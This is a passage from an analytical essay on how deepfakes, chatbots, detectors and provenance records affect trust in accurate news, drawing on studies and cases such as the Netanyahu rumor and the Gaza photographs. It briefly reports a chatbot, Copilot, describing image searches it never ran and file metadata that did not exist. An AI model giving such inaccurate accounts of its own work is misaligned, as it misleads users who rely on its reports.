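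The other is passive regulation. Anyone who speaks about a public event knows it may have been recorded, and so has a reason to be careful. In 2017 President Trump hinted on Twitter that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. No tapes appeared, and many observers trusted Comey more because he had given his account knowing that the Oval Office might be bugged.

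In Rini's view, recordings can play this part because they let people perceive an event instead of taking somebody's word for it. For example, she had visited the Temple of Concordia in Sicily, and a painting of it by Leo von Klenze looked wrong to her. A photograph confirmed that the painter had arranged the temple and the city in a way no viewer could see them. She treated the painting like a person's description, and the photograph as something closer to seeing the place again.

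In the harbour these roles are reversed. The newspaper's article is true testimony, and the picture looks like a recording that exposes it as false. A resident who believes the picture over the newspaper is trusting an apparent recording over testimony, as people rightly did with the Nixon tape.

Rini worries less that fakes will fool people than that people will stop trusting recordings altogether. She imagines a series of "backstop crises", public disputes over whether an important recording is real, each of which would make people warier of the next recording. Recordings would then be no better evidence than paintings, and their credibility would depend on the reputation of whoever made them. Without trusted recordings to expose lies, people would have less reason to be truthful.

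She treats still photographs as a partial exception. Photoshop had already weakened them as evidence, she suggests, and people got by because they could ask for the video. When a strange picture of Joe Biden apparently nibbling his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist found footage of the event, which showed something almost as strange. In 2016, after a Trump campaign manager grabbed a reporter's arm and the campaign said no camera had caught it, reporters found two videos of it from different angles. A second angle used to be strong evidence because nobody could fake one overnight, but one user can now generate several matching views of an event.

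### Mimics

The philosopher Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), describes the damage as a loss of information. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument through one of Fallis's examples. The venomous coral snake has a distinctive pattern that warns off predators, but some harmless king snakes look almost the same. Where king snakes are common, the pattern is weaker evidence that a snake is dangerous, even though the pattern itself has not changed. A signal carries less information the more often it appears when the thing it signals is absent.

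In the harbour example, that amount is nine. As fakes become common, a picture of a burning ship becomes more likely to appear when no ship is burning, so a sensible viewer should lower the number. If she lowers it to three, the picture raises her belief in the fire only to 0.43. Because this is below one half, the newspaper's credibility now rises slightly, to 0.82, when it denies the fire.

This helps a newspaper that contradicts a fake but hurts one that publishes a genuine photograph of a real fire, because that photograph also brings her confidence to only 0.43 unless she knows where it came from. Accurate outlets are worst off in between, when fakes are already common and convincing but viewers still trust pictures as they did when fakes were rare.

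Fallis told Northeastern University that he wanted to know how deepfakes cause false beliefs, how they keep people from true ones, and whether they undermine the justification even for true beliefs. Harris extends the argument to fake news, fraudulent science and false online identities. He points out that people may give up on a question because checking would take too long, even if they are sure they could do it. He also builds on a point of Rini's to explain another source of suspicion. If a politician can dismiss any footage as fake, lying becomes less risky, and people who realize this have a reason to be warier of everyone's word, including a newspaper's, even if they have never fallen for a fake.

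### Replies to the pessimists

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that learning from recordings has always meant relying on other people. He draws on the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, who argues that a person reading a thermometer depends on those who designed and maintained it. Someone who learns from a photograph similarly depends on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, with rules that its members enforce. On this view, newspaper photographs have been trustworthy largely because photographers who doctor them get into trouble. Deepfakes break the rules and so make recordings somewhat less reliable, but people were already cropping, slowing down and miscaptioning them.

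History supports his argument. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert faked photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had briefly held the city. He photographed streets after the Commune had fallen, posed actors separately, and pasted the heads of real communards onto the actors' bodies. The prints sold widely. Some films of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898 were made with toy boats. Newspapers routinely touched up pictures until around the turn of the century, when reporters and then photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and turned "faker" into an insult.

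He concludes that people restored trust in pictures mainly by changing their practices, and he thinks the current preoccupation with detecting fakes distracts from distrust of media institutions, some of it justified. If he is right, a news photograph should still carry weight because of who published it, and a picture from an unknown account should carry very little.

Part of his case is out of date. In 2023 he could describe most deepfakes as clumsy and say that making one took skill, a large set of images and a powerful computer. The fake video of President Zelensky that surfaced in 2022, with its head off-center on its neck, was a fair example. None of that is true of image tools in 2026. His argument about social rules doesn't depend on those claims, but it has a different weakness. Newspapers could discipline the photographers who worked for them, but they can't discipline an anonymous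 account, and in the first hour after an explosion many people look at whatever their neighbours forward, regardless of who made it.

Others doubt that the threat is large. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may lead people to believe more false things, but draws on a richer account of animal signaling to argue that the harm might still be negligible, since predators keep avoiding coral-snake patterns even though mimics exist. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes both Rini's and Fallis's conclusions and argues that the technology is not especially suited to producing believable political misinformation. A fake of a politician must fit that person's known character and record, but a fake of an unexplained blast at night has no such constraint, so Sorell's argument is less reassuring for breaking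 news than for election campaigns.

In a footnote, Habgood-Coote suggests that testimony may never have needed recordings to keep it honest, because people can check one source against another. This possibility matters more for the harbour example than the argument about perception does, and the model supports it. If a second newspaper, equally credible and independent of the resident's own, also denies the fire, her belief in the fire drops from 0.27 to 0.06. The credibility of her own newspaper rises from 0.72 to 0.85, which is higher than before she saw the picture. A second honest report raises that credibility nearly as much as seeing the quay does.

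The second denial works only if she thinks the newspapers are independent. If she believes that they are either both honest or both part of one system that always denies, the second denial lowers her belief in the fire only from 0.36 to 0.33. It also lowers her trust in her own newspaper further, from 0.57 to 0.53, because the more outlets agree, the more she suspects that somebody has told them what to say.

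## Authentic pictures taken for fakes

A real picture can also make a reader distrust an accurate newspaper. Suppose the harbour town's newspaper publishes a resident's phone video of the transformer throwing sparks. The video is short, dark and blurry, and a reader comments that it is obviously AI. He never saw the fake image of the burning ship that made another resident distrust the newspaper, but he knows that anyone can now make such a video, so he decides that the newspaper has published a fabrication.

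### Suspicion and skill

He may look hard to fool, but so does someone who calls every picture fake. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgments, separates a viewer's skill from her readiness to say "fake". It uses two rates, which *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) defines for pictures. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated pictures that a viewer calls AI. The false-alarm rate is the share of real pictures that she calls AI. From these come two measures:

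d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the viewer is better at telling real pictures from fakes. The criterion, c, is her threshold, which is positive if she leans toward calling pictures real and negative if she leans toward calling them AI.

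Suppose a viewer sees 100 pictures in a day, 90 real and 10 fake, and flags 60 percent of the fakes and 10 percent of the real ones. Then she reads about a fake that fooled thousands of people and becomes stricter, without learning anything that would help her spot one. She now flags 80 percent of the fakes and 24 percent of the real pictures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged, out of 10 | 6 | 8 |
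| Real pictures flagged, out of 90 | 9 | about 22 |
| Correct judgments, out of 100 | 87 | about 76 |
| Share of flagged pictures that are fake | 40% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c | 0.5 | −0.1 |

She catches two more fakes and rejects about 13 more real pictures. Her discernment, measured by d′, has not changed. The gap between the two rates, the simpler measure from the earlier school class example, grows from 50 to 56 points, which would look like a small improvement. But the gap can widen when a viewer's threshold moves, even if she is no better at telling real pictures from fakes.

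If accurate outlets published most of the 90 real pictures, her new strictness mostly hurts them. Each time she rejects one of their photographs as fake, she has a reason to think the outlet is careless or dishonest.

### Where people set the threshold

Most tests have not found that people are too quick to call real pictures fake. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), young adults recognized 85.7 percent of real portraits and 84.7 percent of AI-generated ones, so they showed almost no bias either way. One AI model in the same test was strict, catching every fake but calling 22.7 percent of the real photographs AI. Other people tend to accept images as real. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants accepted about 80 percent of real images but caught only 58 percent of AI images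 of everyday life and 40 percent of those showing special scenarios. The research review in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) also notes a bias toward judging images authentic.

People are often also poor at telling real pictures from AI-generated ones. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged deliberately difficult pictures and were right 54 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. People with so little skill gain almost nothing by becoming stricter, because they reject more real pictures nearly as fast as they catch more fakes.

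Participants in these tests are told that some of the pictures are fake and are asked about each one. The tests can't show whether knowing about fakes lowers belief in real footage, which requires changing what people know and then measuring what they believe. *After Deception* comes closer, with an experiment in which 951 German participants saw or heard real or fake media and then learned which it was. Those who learned that a deepfake had fooled them rated media as less credible, while the control group's ratings held steady. Confidence in their own abilities fell even among people who had seen authentic news. But the researchers measured these changes right after an unpleasant surprise, and some loss of trust is a sensible response to being fooled.

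*A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation* (Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025) cites an older experiment with a similar result. Vaccari and Chadwick found in 2020 that watching a deepfake did not necessarily deceive people but made them less certain about what they had seen and less trusting of news on social media. People may trust newspapers, by contrast, precisely because anyone can post on social media.

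### Netanyahu's sixth finger

In March 2026, in the second week of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a rumor spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the rumor day by day. On March 9, people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother and shared unrelated footage of a burning house. Others noticed that two American envoys had canceled a visit to Israel. On March 11, Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting. The same day, someone posted a video of a man who looked like Netanyahu lying on a heap of rubble. The video was probably AI-generated, since one of the workers around the man vanished.

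On March 12 Netanyahu gave his first press conference since the war began, by video. An X user posted a frame in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers, a common flaw in AI-generated pictures, and asked if he was "no more". The post drew nearly five million views, according to Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust* (2026). Thompson, in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, found the moment 34 seconds into the official recording. A crease on the side of the hand briefly casts a shadow, and the frames just before and after show five fingers. The posted frame was genuine and carried the logos of several news channels, so anyone who believed the claim would conclude that those channels had broadcast a fake.

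Fact-checkers at Snopes and PolitiFact soon explained the apparent sixth finger. But *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that when X users asked Grok about the footage, it called the footage AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence.

More supposed evidence that Netanyahu was dead appeared on March 13. One post, which drew 8.3 million views, paired the words "Netanyahu is dead" with a clip of the US treasury secretary leaving a Sky News interview because the president wanted him. Another account posted a screenshot in which the prime minister's office seemed to say that Netanyahu's status was unconfirmed. No news organization reported such a statement, and the office's real account had posted about something else.

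On March 15 Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, in which he joked about his death and showed five fingers on each hand. Viewers replied that his movements should have spilled the coffee and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok called this video a deepfake too. The café then published its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero found that earlier images of the interior matched the video. GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no sign of AI. Neither did three expert teams enlisted through the human rights organization WITNESS, who judged the video very likely authentic. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their analysis but established that the screen showed 2026.

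On March 16 he posted a video of himself talking to people outdoors. This time a ring seemed to vanish from his finger in some frames, almost certainly because of video compression. A Community Notes warning on X cited the ring and called the footage fake. The next day he appeared in a hallway with the American ambassador, confirmed that he was alive, and held up his hands again.

### How proof became new material

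Each video addressed the previous objection but gave doubters new footage to examine. They kept finding things that looked wrong because they had so many details to check. Suppose that any one detail of a genuine compressed video, such as a pocket, a shadow or a ring, has a 1 percent chance of looking wrong. Someone who checks 50 details has a 39 percent chance of finding at least one oddity, and a crowd that checks 300 has a 95 percent chance. The crowd then shares the oddity and forgets the details that looked normal. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies such footage, told Chowdhury that people whose evidence was disproved moved on to the next piece without admitting the mistake.

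The videos were also weak evidence to anyone who already thought the Israeli government was hiding Netanyahu's death, since such a person would expect it to release a video whether he was alive or dead. Confirmation from an Iranian official that he was alive would have been more convincing, but Israel had little means of arranging that.

Some suspicion was reasonable. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) notes that the lab's researchers had found the previous fall that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Someone who knew this had reason to want more than one official clip, but not to trust a shadow on a hand over tests by several independent experts.

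People who believed Netanyahu was dead and rejected the press conference accepted fakes and dismissed real footage, depending on which fitted the story. This was not general skepticism, because a viewer who had simply become stricter would also have doubted the man on the rubble and the screenshot. The available counts do not show how many people reacted this way. A search for the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" found 218,580 uses on six platforms between March 9 and 17, but posts that deny the rumor or joke about it can also contain those words.

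People mistook authentic videos for fakes before the image tools of 2026 existed. In 2022, supporters of Ukraine dismissed a video of Vladimir Putin because of a glitch near his hand. In Gabon, a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped bring about a failed coup.

### The liar's dividend

Netanyahu wanted people to accept the footage, and others had an interest in calling it fake. More often, the person in the recording wants people to think it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain when they can dismiss authentic evidence against them as fabricated. This excuse becomes more plausible as more people learn about deepfakes.

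*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander before the International Criminal Court who responds to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned the voice. The claim can help him in the proceedings even if the judges don't believe it, presumably because the other side must spend time and money proving the recording genuine. Sam Gregory, who heads WITNESS, told Chowdhury that human rights groups already have real footage validated in advance because they expect such challenges.

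*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether falsely dismissing a real scandal as untrue works on voters. In five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, 15,287 American adults learned of a real scandal in which a former politician, from either party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Most read about it, and 3,467 watched a video. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement that the story was false, which either stressed that nobody can know what is true nowadays or blamed political opponents.

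When a politician responded to a written report by claiming it was misinformation, support for the politician rose by 0.17 standard deviations if the claim appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 if it attacked opponents. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a claim of misinformation. People from the other party also became less opposed.

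The claims mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the attack on opponents in November 2022. By then 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in early 2021, so the claims may have become more believable. That experiment also ran just after an election, when people were more partisan. Few people could make a convincing fake video in 2021 or 2022, so the weak result may not hold now.

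It is also unclear how much of the dividend comes from fear of fakes. In another of the experiments, with 2,996 people, politicians who claimed misinformation got 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologized, and those who simply denied the story got 0.05 more than those who apologized. The difference between the claim and the denial could be due to chance. Politicians may benefit from denials today much as they did before deepfakes.

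More recent evidence on video looks worse at first. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation of drunkenness. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologized or called the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the video a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologized. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

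But the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, and part of the difference surely arises because an apology admits the offense. The statistical analysis supports this, since only about a sixth of the advantage (0.20 of 1.22 points) came through the belief that the video was manipulated. The sample was also small, most participants were students, and none of them could vote for these politicians. Partisans may not need an excuse to doubt a scandal. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* summarizes two experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020, which led to the conclusion that people tend to doubt a scandal that hurts their own party, whatever the evidence.

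Neither team found that a false claim of fakery directly lowered general trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues did find lower trust after such a claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that journalists got the story right. Only 23 to 33 percent of people in their groups that saw no response trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall. Schiff's team also removed most signs of which outlet reported the scandal, for example by cropping news banners out of the videos, so participants did not know which outlet to turn against.

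Their second experiment gives some hope to accurate outlets. The politician's claim raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations, and that gain disappeared when a fact-check rejecting the claim followed.

### When somebody else cries fake

In breaking news, the person who calls a picture fake is often a stranger with no scandal to hide. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested the effect of such an accusation on an authentic speech. The researchers showed 788 people in the Netherlands a little-watched video of Frans Timmermans, a senior European Union official, talking about climate policy. Some participants then read a forged fact-check that called his claims inaccurate, others read one that called the video a deepfake made by the climate lobby, and a control group read neither. The researchers questioned everyone again three days later.

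Both forged fact-checks lowered the credibility of the speech, and the effect lasted at least three days. The drop was about the same for each, even though participants found the accusation of deepfakery harder to believe than the accusation of inaccuracy. In a pretest with 108 people, the speech scored 4.37 out of 7 with no fact-check, 3.84 with the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 with the accusation of deepfakery. Support for the climate policy itself did not change.

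The speech lost more credibility among people who considered climate change urgent, the opposite of what Hameleers and Marquart predicted. People who already doubted Timmermans perhaps had little belief left to lose. If the same holds for the harbour newspaper, a forged fact-check of its transformer video would damage its credibility most among readers who had believed it.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two groups that had seen the same material in the first round still rated the speech significantly differently, so some of the gaps between groups may come from who happened to be in them.

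### Belief by default

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory may explain why an accusation can work even if people don't find it very credible. Levine argues that people accept what they are told unless something makes them suspicious. This is usually sensible, since most communication is honest and nobody has time to check all of it. Dobber and colleagues list the five kinds of trigger he describes, all of which appeared in the rumor about Netanyahu.

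| Trigger | In the Netanyahu rumor |
|---|---|
| A motive to deceive | A government at war might hide its leader's death |
| Behavior that seems dishonest | The treasury secretary looked "noticeably shaken" after his call |
| A message that does not hang together | A ring that came and went |
| A clash with what people know | A hand with six fingers |
| A warning from a third party | Grok and the Community Notes |

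The theory is less helpful when two messages conflict. Participants in the German experiment could accept either the video or the politician's statement by default, and Grohmann and colleagues conclude that the default favored the statement. The theory could also have explained the opposite result.

In *The (Un)Intended Consequences of Emphasizing the Threats of Mis- and Disinformation*, Hameleers (2023) argues that constant attention to false information may itself lower trust in accurate news. He suggests that people rarely encounter disinformation but often hear about it, and that the warnings could push them from a truth default to a deception default, in which they presume that what they see is false. In his experiment, people who saw a warning meant to protect them rated accurate information as less credible.

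Dobber and colleagues doubt the last step. They point out that the warned participants' credibility ratings still averaged 3.95 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly the midpoint, which suggests uncertainty more than disbelief. Uncertain people might turn to journalism because journalists check things. To test this, the researchers gave 658 Dutch adults one of six articles in June 2023. Five were about generative AI and ranged from neutral to alarmist, and the sixth, for comparison, was about older workers.

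Trust in journalism was 0.44 points lower among people who read the alarmist article than among those who read the control article, about older workers. It was 0.35 points lower among those who read an article about what society could lose. Articles with a neutral, hopeful or reassuring tone made no significant difference. These results support Hameleers's worry about alarm but not his account of how it works, because the alarmed readers were no less certain when they judged whether four captioned news pictures were real, and no more cynical about journalism. They may have just disliked the article. Dobber and colleagues also compared five articles with the control on at least five measures, and about one in 25 such comparisons should look significant by chance. Two looked significant, though both involved the articles written to worry people.

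A better reply to Hameleers is that alarm may sometimes be justified. His premise that deception is rare rests on estimates that disinformation makes up 1 to 6 percent of what people in Europe and the United States read and watch. Those estimates cover ordinary days and predate the current image tools. During the Iran war, X accounts that posted AI-generated content about it drew more than a billion views, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue figure that Arab News reports.

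A stricter threshold works better when fakes are common enough. If half of the 100 pictures were fake, the viewer in the earlier example would judge 75 correctly with her old threshold and 78 with the stricter one. If rejecting a real picture is as bad as believing a fake, the two thresholds do equally well at about 41 fakes in 100. A resident deciding whether to flee a burning ship might weigh those errors very differently from a reader deciding whether to trust a newspaper. Neither knows how many of the pictures she sees are fake.

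## Chatbots, detectors and provenance records as judges of authenticity

A good check could make a viewer better at telling real pictures from fakes, whereas becoming stricter or more lenient does not. The harbour resident can upload the picture of the burning ship to a chatbot and ask whether it is real. She can run it through a detector, a program trained to recognize traces of AI generation, and get a percentage. Or she can look for a provenance record, data in or attached to the file that describes how the picture was made and changed, though often she will find none. If a tool wrongly labels the ship picture real or the newspaper's own photograph fake, people may blame the newspaper.

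### How a chatbot checks a photograph

A reverse image search, such as Google's or TinEye's, computes a kind of fingerprint from a picture's colors, shapes and textures and looks for matching copies. According to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, the chatbots that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested in 2025 mostly searched by text instead. They described the photograph, turned the description into search terms, and refined the search until they reached an answer.

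Perplexity correctly identified a picture of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain, from a license plate, the trim on the buildings and the muddy brown water. Grok picked up many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt and answered that the floods were in Venice, Italy. A ChatGPT model mistook a picture of a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one from wartime Ukraine, because the words that describe a collapsed kitchen ceiling are much the same anywhere.

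In one test, seven chatbots answered questions about ten genuine photographs by professional photojournalists. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly named the place, date and photographer, but few users need all three details. Every chatbot also wrongly called at least one photograph AI-generated, and one ChatGPT model did so for six. Microsoft's Copilot placed a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar at a cathedral in Moscow, after describing image searches it had not run and metadata the file did not contain.

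GPT-5, the newest model in the test, got more right, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search. Chatbots also mistake fabricated images for real ones. The news agency AFP (2025) traced a fabricated picture of a protest to Google's Gemini, but Gemini and Copilot both identified it as genuine.

### When there is nothing yet to find

A chatbot's training data ends before the news begins, so its answer about a breaking event depends on what it finds online, but it does not always run a search. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ChatGPT's answer to the magazine *Wired* was "That didn't happen." Two days later it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) explains that live searches take time and computing power, so the software decides for each question whether to run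 one. Perplexity's answer also suggested that reports of the capture probably came from misinformation. A reader who believed it would have distrusted the newspapers that reported the capture accurately.

In the harbour town, even a search would find little in the first hour, and the chatbot might treat the lack of coverage as evidence that the picture is fake. In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because it could not find the picture in reputable outlets, where it expected such a striking scene to appear. By that reasoning, a picture from the only photographer on the quay would always look fake, because nobody else has it yet.

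The British charity Full Fact measured how much chatbots depend on published fact-checks. From February 2026, its reporters put questions about viral claims to versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterward. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real, and all three gave corrected answers once the fact-check was online.

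Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated from the 39 errors. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that its current website debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that reporters had supplied links to posts rather than the image files. Ordinary users may therefore get better answers, but neither objection explains why a published fact-check helped so much.

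A chatbot's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that many chatbots answered factual questions about same-day news with 94 to 96 percent accuracy. When researchers asked flawed questions of the kind real users ask, such as ones with a false premise, accuracy fell from 88–96 percent to as low as 19 percent. A resident who asks "Was there a ship fire?" may therefore get a much better answer than one who asks "Why is the newspaper hiding the ship fire?"

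### How often chatbots are right

Chatbots' scores depend heavily on the test. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In July, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda, and the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots failed less often than search engines, whose first page of results sometimes contained only false information. Both tests used only false stories, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

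*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared chatbots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts from X. Grok's verdicts matched a human fact-checker's 54.5 percent of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7 percent of the time. The human fact-checkers matched each other only 64 percent of the time, because many posts are partly true. By that standard, the chatbots did somewhat worse than a second professional would have.

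Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok whether a post was true. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent of the posts true. This is somewhat reassuring for accurate outlets, because a checker that confirms true posts can remove doubt as well as raise it. But these are Grok's own verdicts, which may be wrong. In a sample, Perplexity agreed with 84 percent of the "true" verdicts and 80 percent of the "false" ones, so Grok is unlikely to have been answering at random. Only 5 percent of the answered requests asked whether an image or video was authentic, so we can learn little from these figures about how Grok judges images. Only 30 percent of Grok's answers named or linked to a source that a user could check.

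Chatbots can also damage an outlet by misquoting it. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC examined AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to EBU (2025), 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. The full report by EBU and BBC describes some answers that attribute an incorrect claim to a news organization that never made it. If a chatbot wrongly tells the harbour resident that her newspaper confirmed the ship fire, she may blame the newspaper.

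### A front page from Gaza

In late July 2025 the French newspaper *Libération* ran a front-page photograph of a starving child in Gaza, taken by Omar al-Qattaa of AFP in the Al-Shati refugee camp. When users asked Grok about the picture, it answered that the photograph came from Yemen in 2016. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), in *Grok, is that Gaza?*, report that this led users to accuse *Libération* of manipulation. The newspaper's fact-checkers then had to establish publicly where the picture came from. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, notes that a reverse image search easily turns up al-Qattaa's original report.

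A few days later Grok made the same mistake with another of al-Qattaa's pictures. It showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City on August 2, but Grok identified her as a seven-year-old Yemeni girl photographed in 2018. People accused a French member of parliament of spreading disinformation for posting the picture. Grok eventually corrected its answer, then repeated the wrong one the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot partly trained on AFP's articles, also placed the photograph in Yemen.

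These errors seem similar to the one about the Moroccan kitchen, since "malnourished child held by her mother" describes photographs from many famines. AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* examined a similar claim about a picture of another girl. A Reuters photographer did photograph a refugee girl of similar age and features in 2014, but none of the older pictures matched.

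In this case the newspaper had published a real photograph with the right caption, and the accusations followed a chatbot's wrong answer rather than a fake image. As in Minneapolis, there is evidence of accusations but not of a loss of trust, and some of the accusers probably already doubted reports of hunger in Gaza.

### Detectors and the rarity of fakes

A detector compares a picture with patterns it learned from known real and AI-generated images, then returns a score such as "92 percent likely AI". Some of those patterns lie in fine detail that platforms discard when they shrink and compress an upload. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) notes that compression and resizing can affect a detector's performance, and that detectors struggle with image generators they were not trained on. Edited photographs are also difficult because most of the picture may be authentic, and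 a single score for the whole image can miss the edited part.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when most pictures are real. Suppose the harbour town's residents share 1,000 pictures on the night of the blast, and 20 of them are AI-generated. The first three detectors in the table are hypothetical, and the last has the error rates of the strict AI model in the portrait test described earlier.

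| Detector | Fakes flagged, out of 20 | Real pictures flagged, out of 980 | Share of flagged pictures that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 10% | 14 | 98 | 13% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 22.7% | 20 | about 222 | 8% |

Almost three quarters of the pictures the second detector flags are real, even though the detector sounds reliable. For nine out of ten of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most 2 of the 980 real pictures.

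If people check only the pictures they already doubt, and half of those are fake, the same detector's flags are right 95 percent of the time. A resident who tests one suspicious picture therefore has more reason to trust a flag than a platform that scans everything its users upload. She loses that advantage if she doubts every picture, or if she tests the newspaper's photographs because she dislikes the newspaper.

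An outlet can lose readers when people mistake its real photographs for AI images. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Participants who believed the picture was AI-generated, even when it was authentic, rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower and were about 10 points less likely to want its newsletter. The researchers assigned the pictures at random but not the beliefs, so some people may have suspected the picture because they already thought little of the outlet.

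### Giving way to the detector

Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, tested whether people follow a detector's verdict. They showed 292 people in the UK ten pictures for ten seconds each, half of them AI-generated. Participants judged each picture and rated their confidence, then saw a commercial detector's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers warned them that such tools are not always right, but used only pictures that this detector had classified correctly.

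Participants who saw realistic pictures changed their answers 41 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those who saw less realistic ones. They were also more likely to change an answer they felt unsure of. Whether the pictures were emotional made no difference.

These percentages probably understate how readily people deferred to the detector, because they include answers that the detector had just confirmed. Participants failed to recognize 46 percent of the realistic AI images and 33 percent of the less realistic ones. If they made mistakes at about the same rate on the pictures that were not AI-generated, they changed their answers nearly as often as they were wrong, and hardly anyone stood by a judgment that the detector contradicted.

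Because the detector was always right, following it could only improve people's answers. The experiment didn't test whether people would have followed a wrong verdict just as easily, though they had no way of telling a wrong verdict from a right one. News photographs look realistic because they are real, so people may be most willing to accept a detector's false alarm about them.

### Signed records and hidden marks

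Checking a provenance record doesn't require guessing from an image's appearance. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, a camera or editing program records statements about the picture, such as when it was taken and what was changed, along with a code calculated from the file. It signs this record with a secret digital key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture without recording the change, the code no longer matches the file.

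The signature on a provenance record shows who vouches for the record and that the file has not changed since it was signed. The caption could still be false, although the signed date would help a careful reader notice an old photograph passed off as new.

Watermarks put the information in the picture itself. Google's SynthID changes an AI-generated image in ways too small for people to see but that software can recognize. A screenshot loses the C2PA record because it is a new file, but a watermark can survive because it is part of the image. Heavier editing can still make the watermark unreadable.

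The large platforms use a mixture of these signals. LinkedIn displays C2PA records when it finds them, and Meta combines technical signals with users' own declarations. TikTok and YouTube require users to disclose realistic AI content, and the platforms label what their own AI tools produce. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61 percent of test uploads carrying standard AI signals received a label. The platforms commonly removed the signals after upload. The audit also sampled deepfakes that experts had identified in risky subject areas, and only 33 percent of these carried a platform's label.

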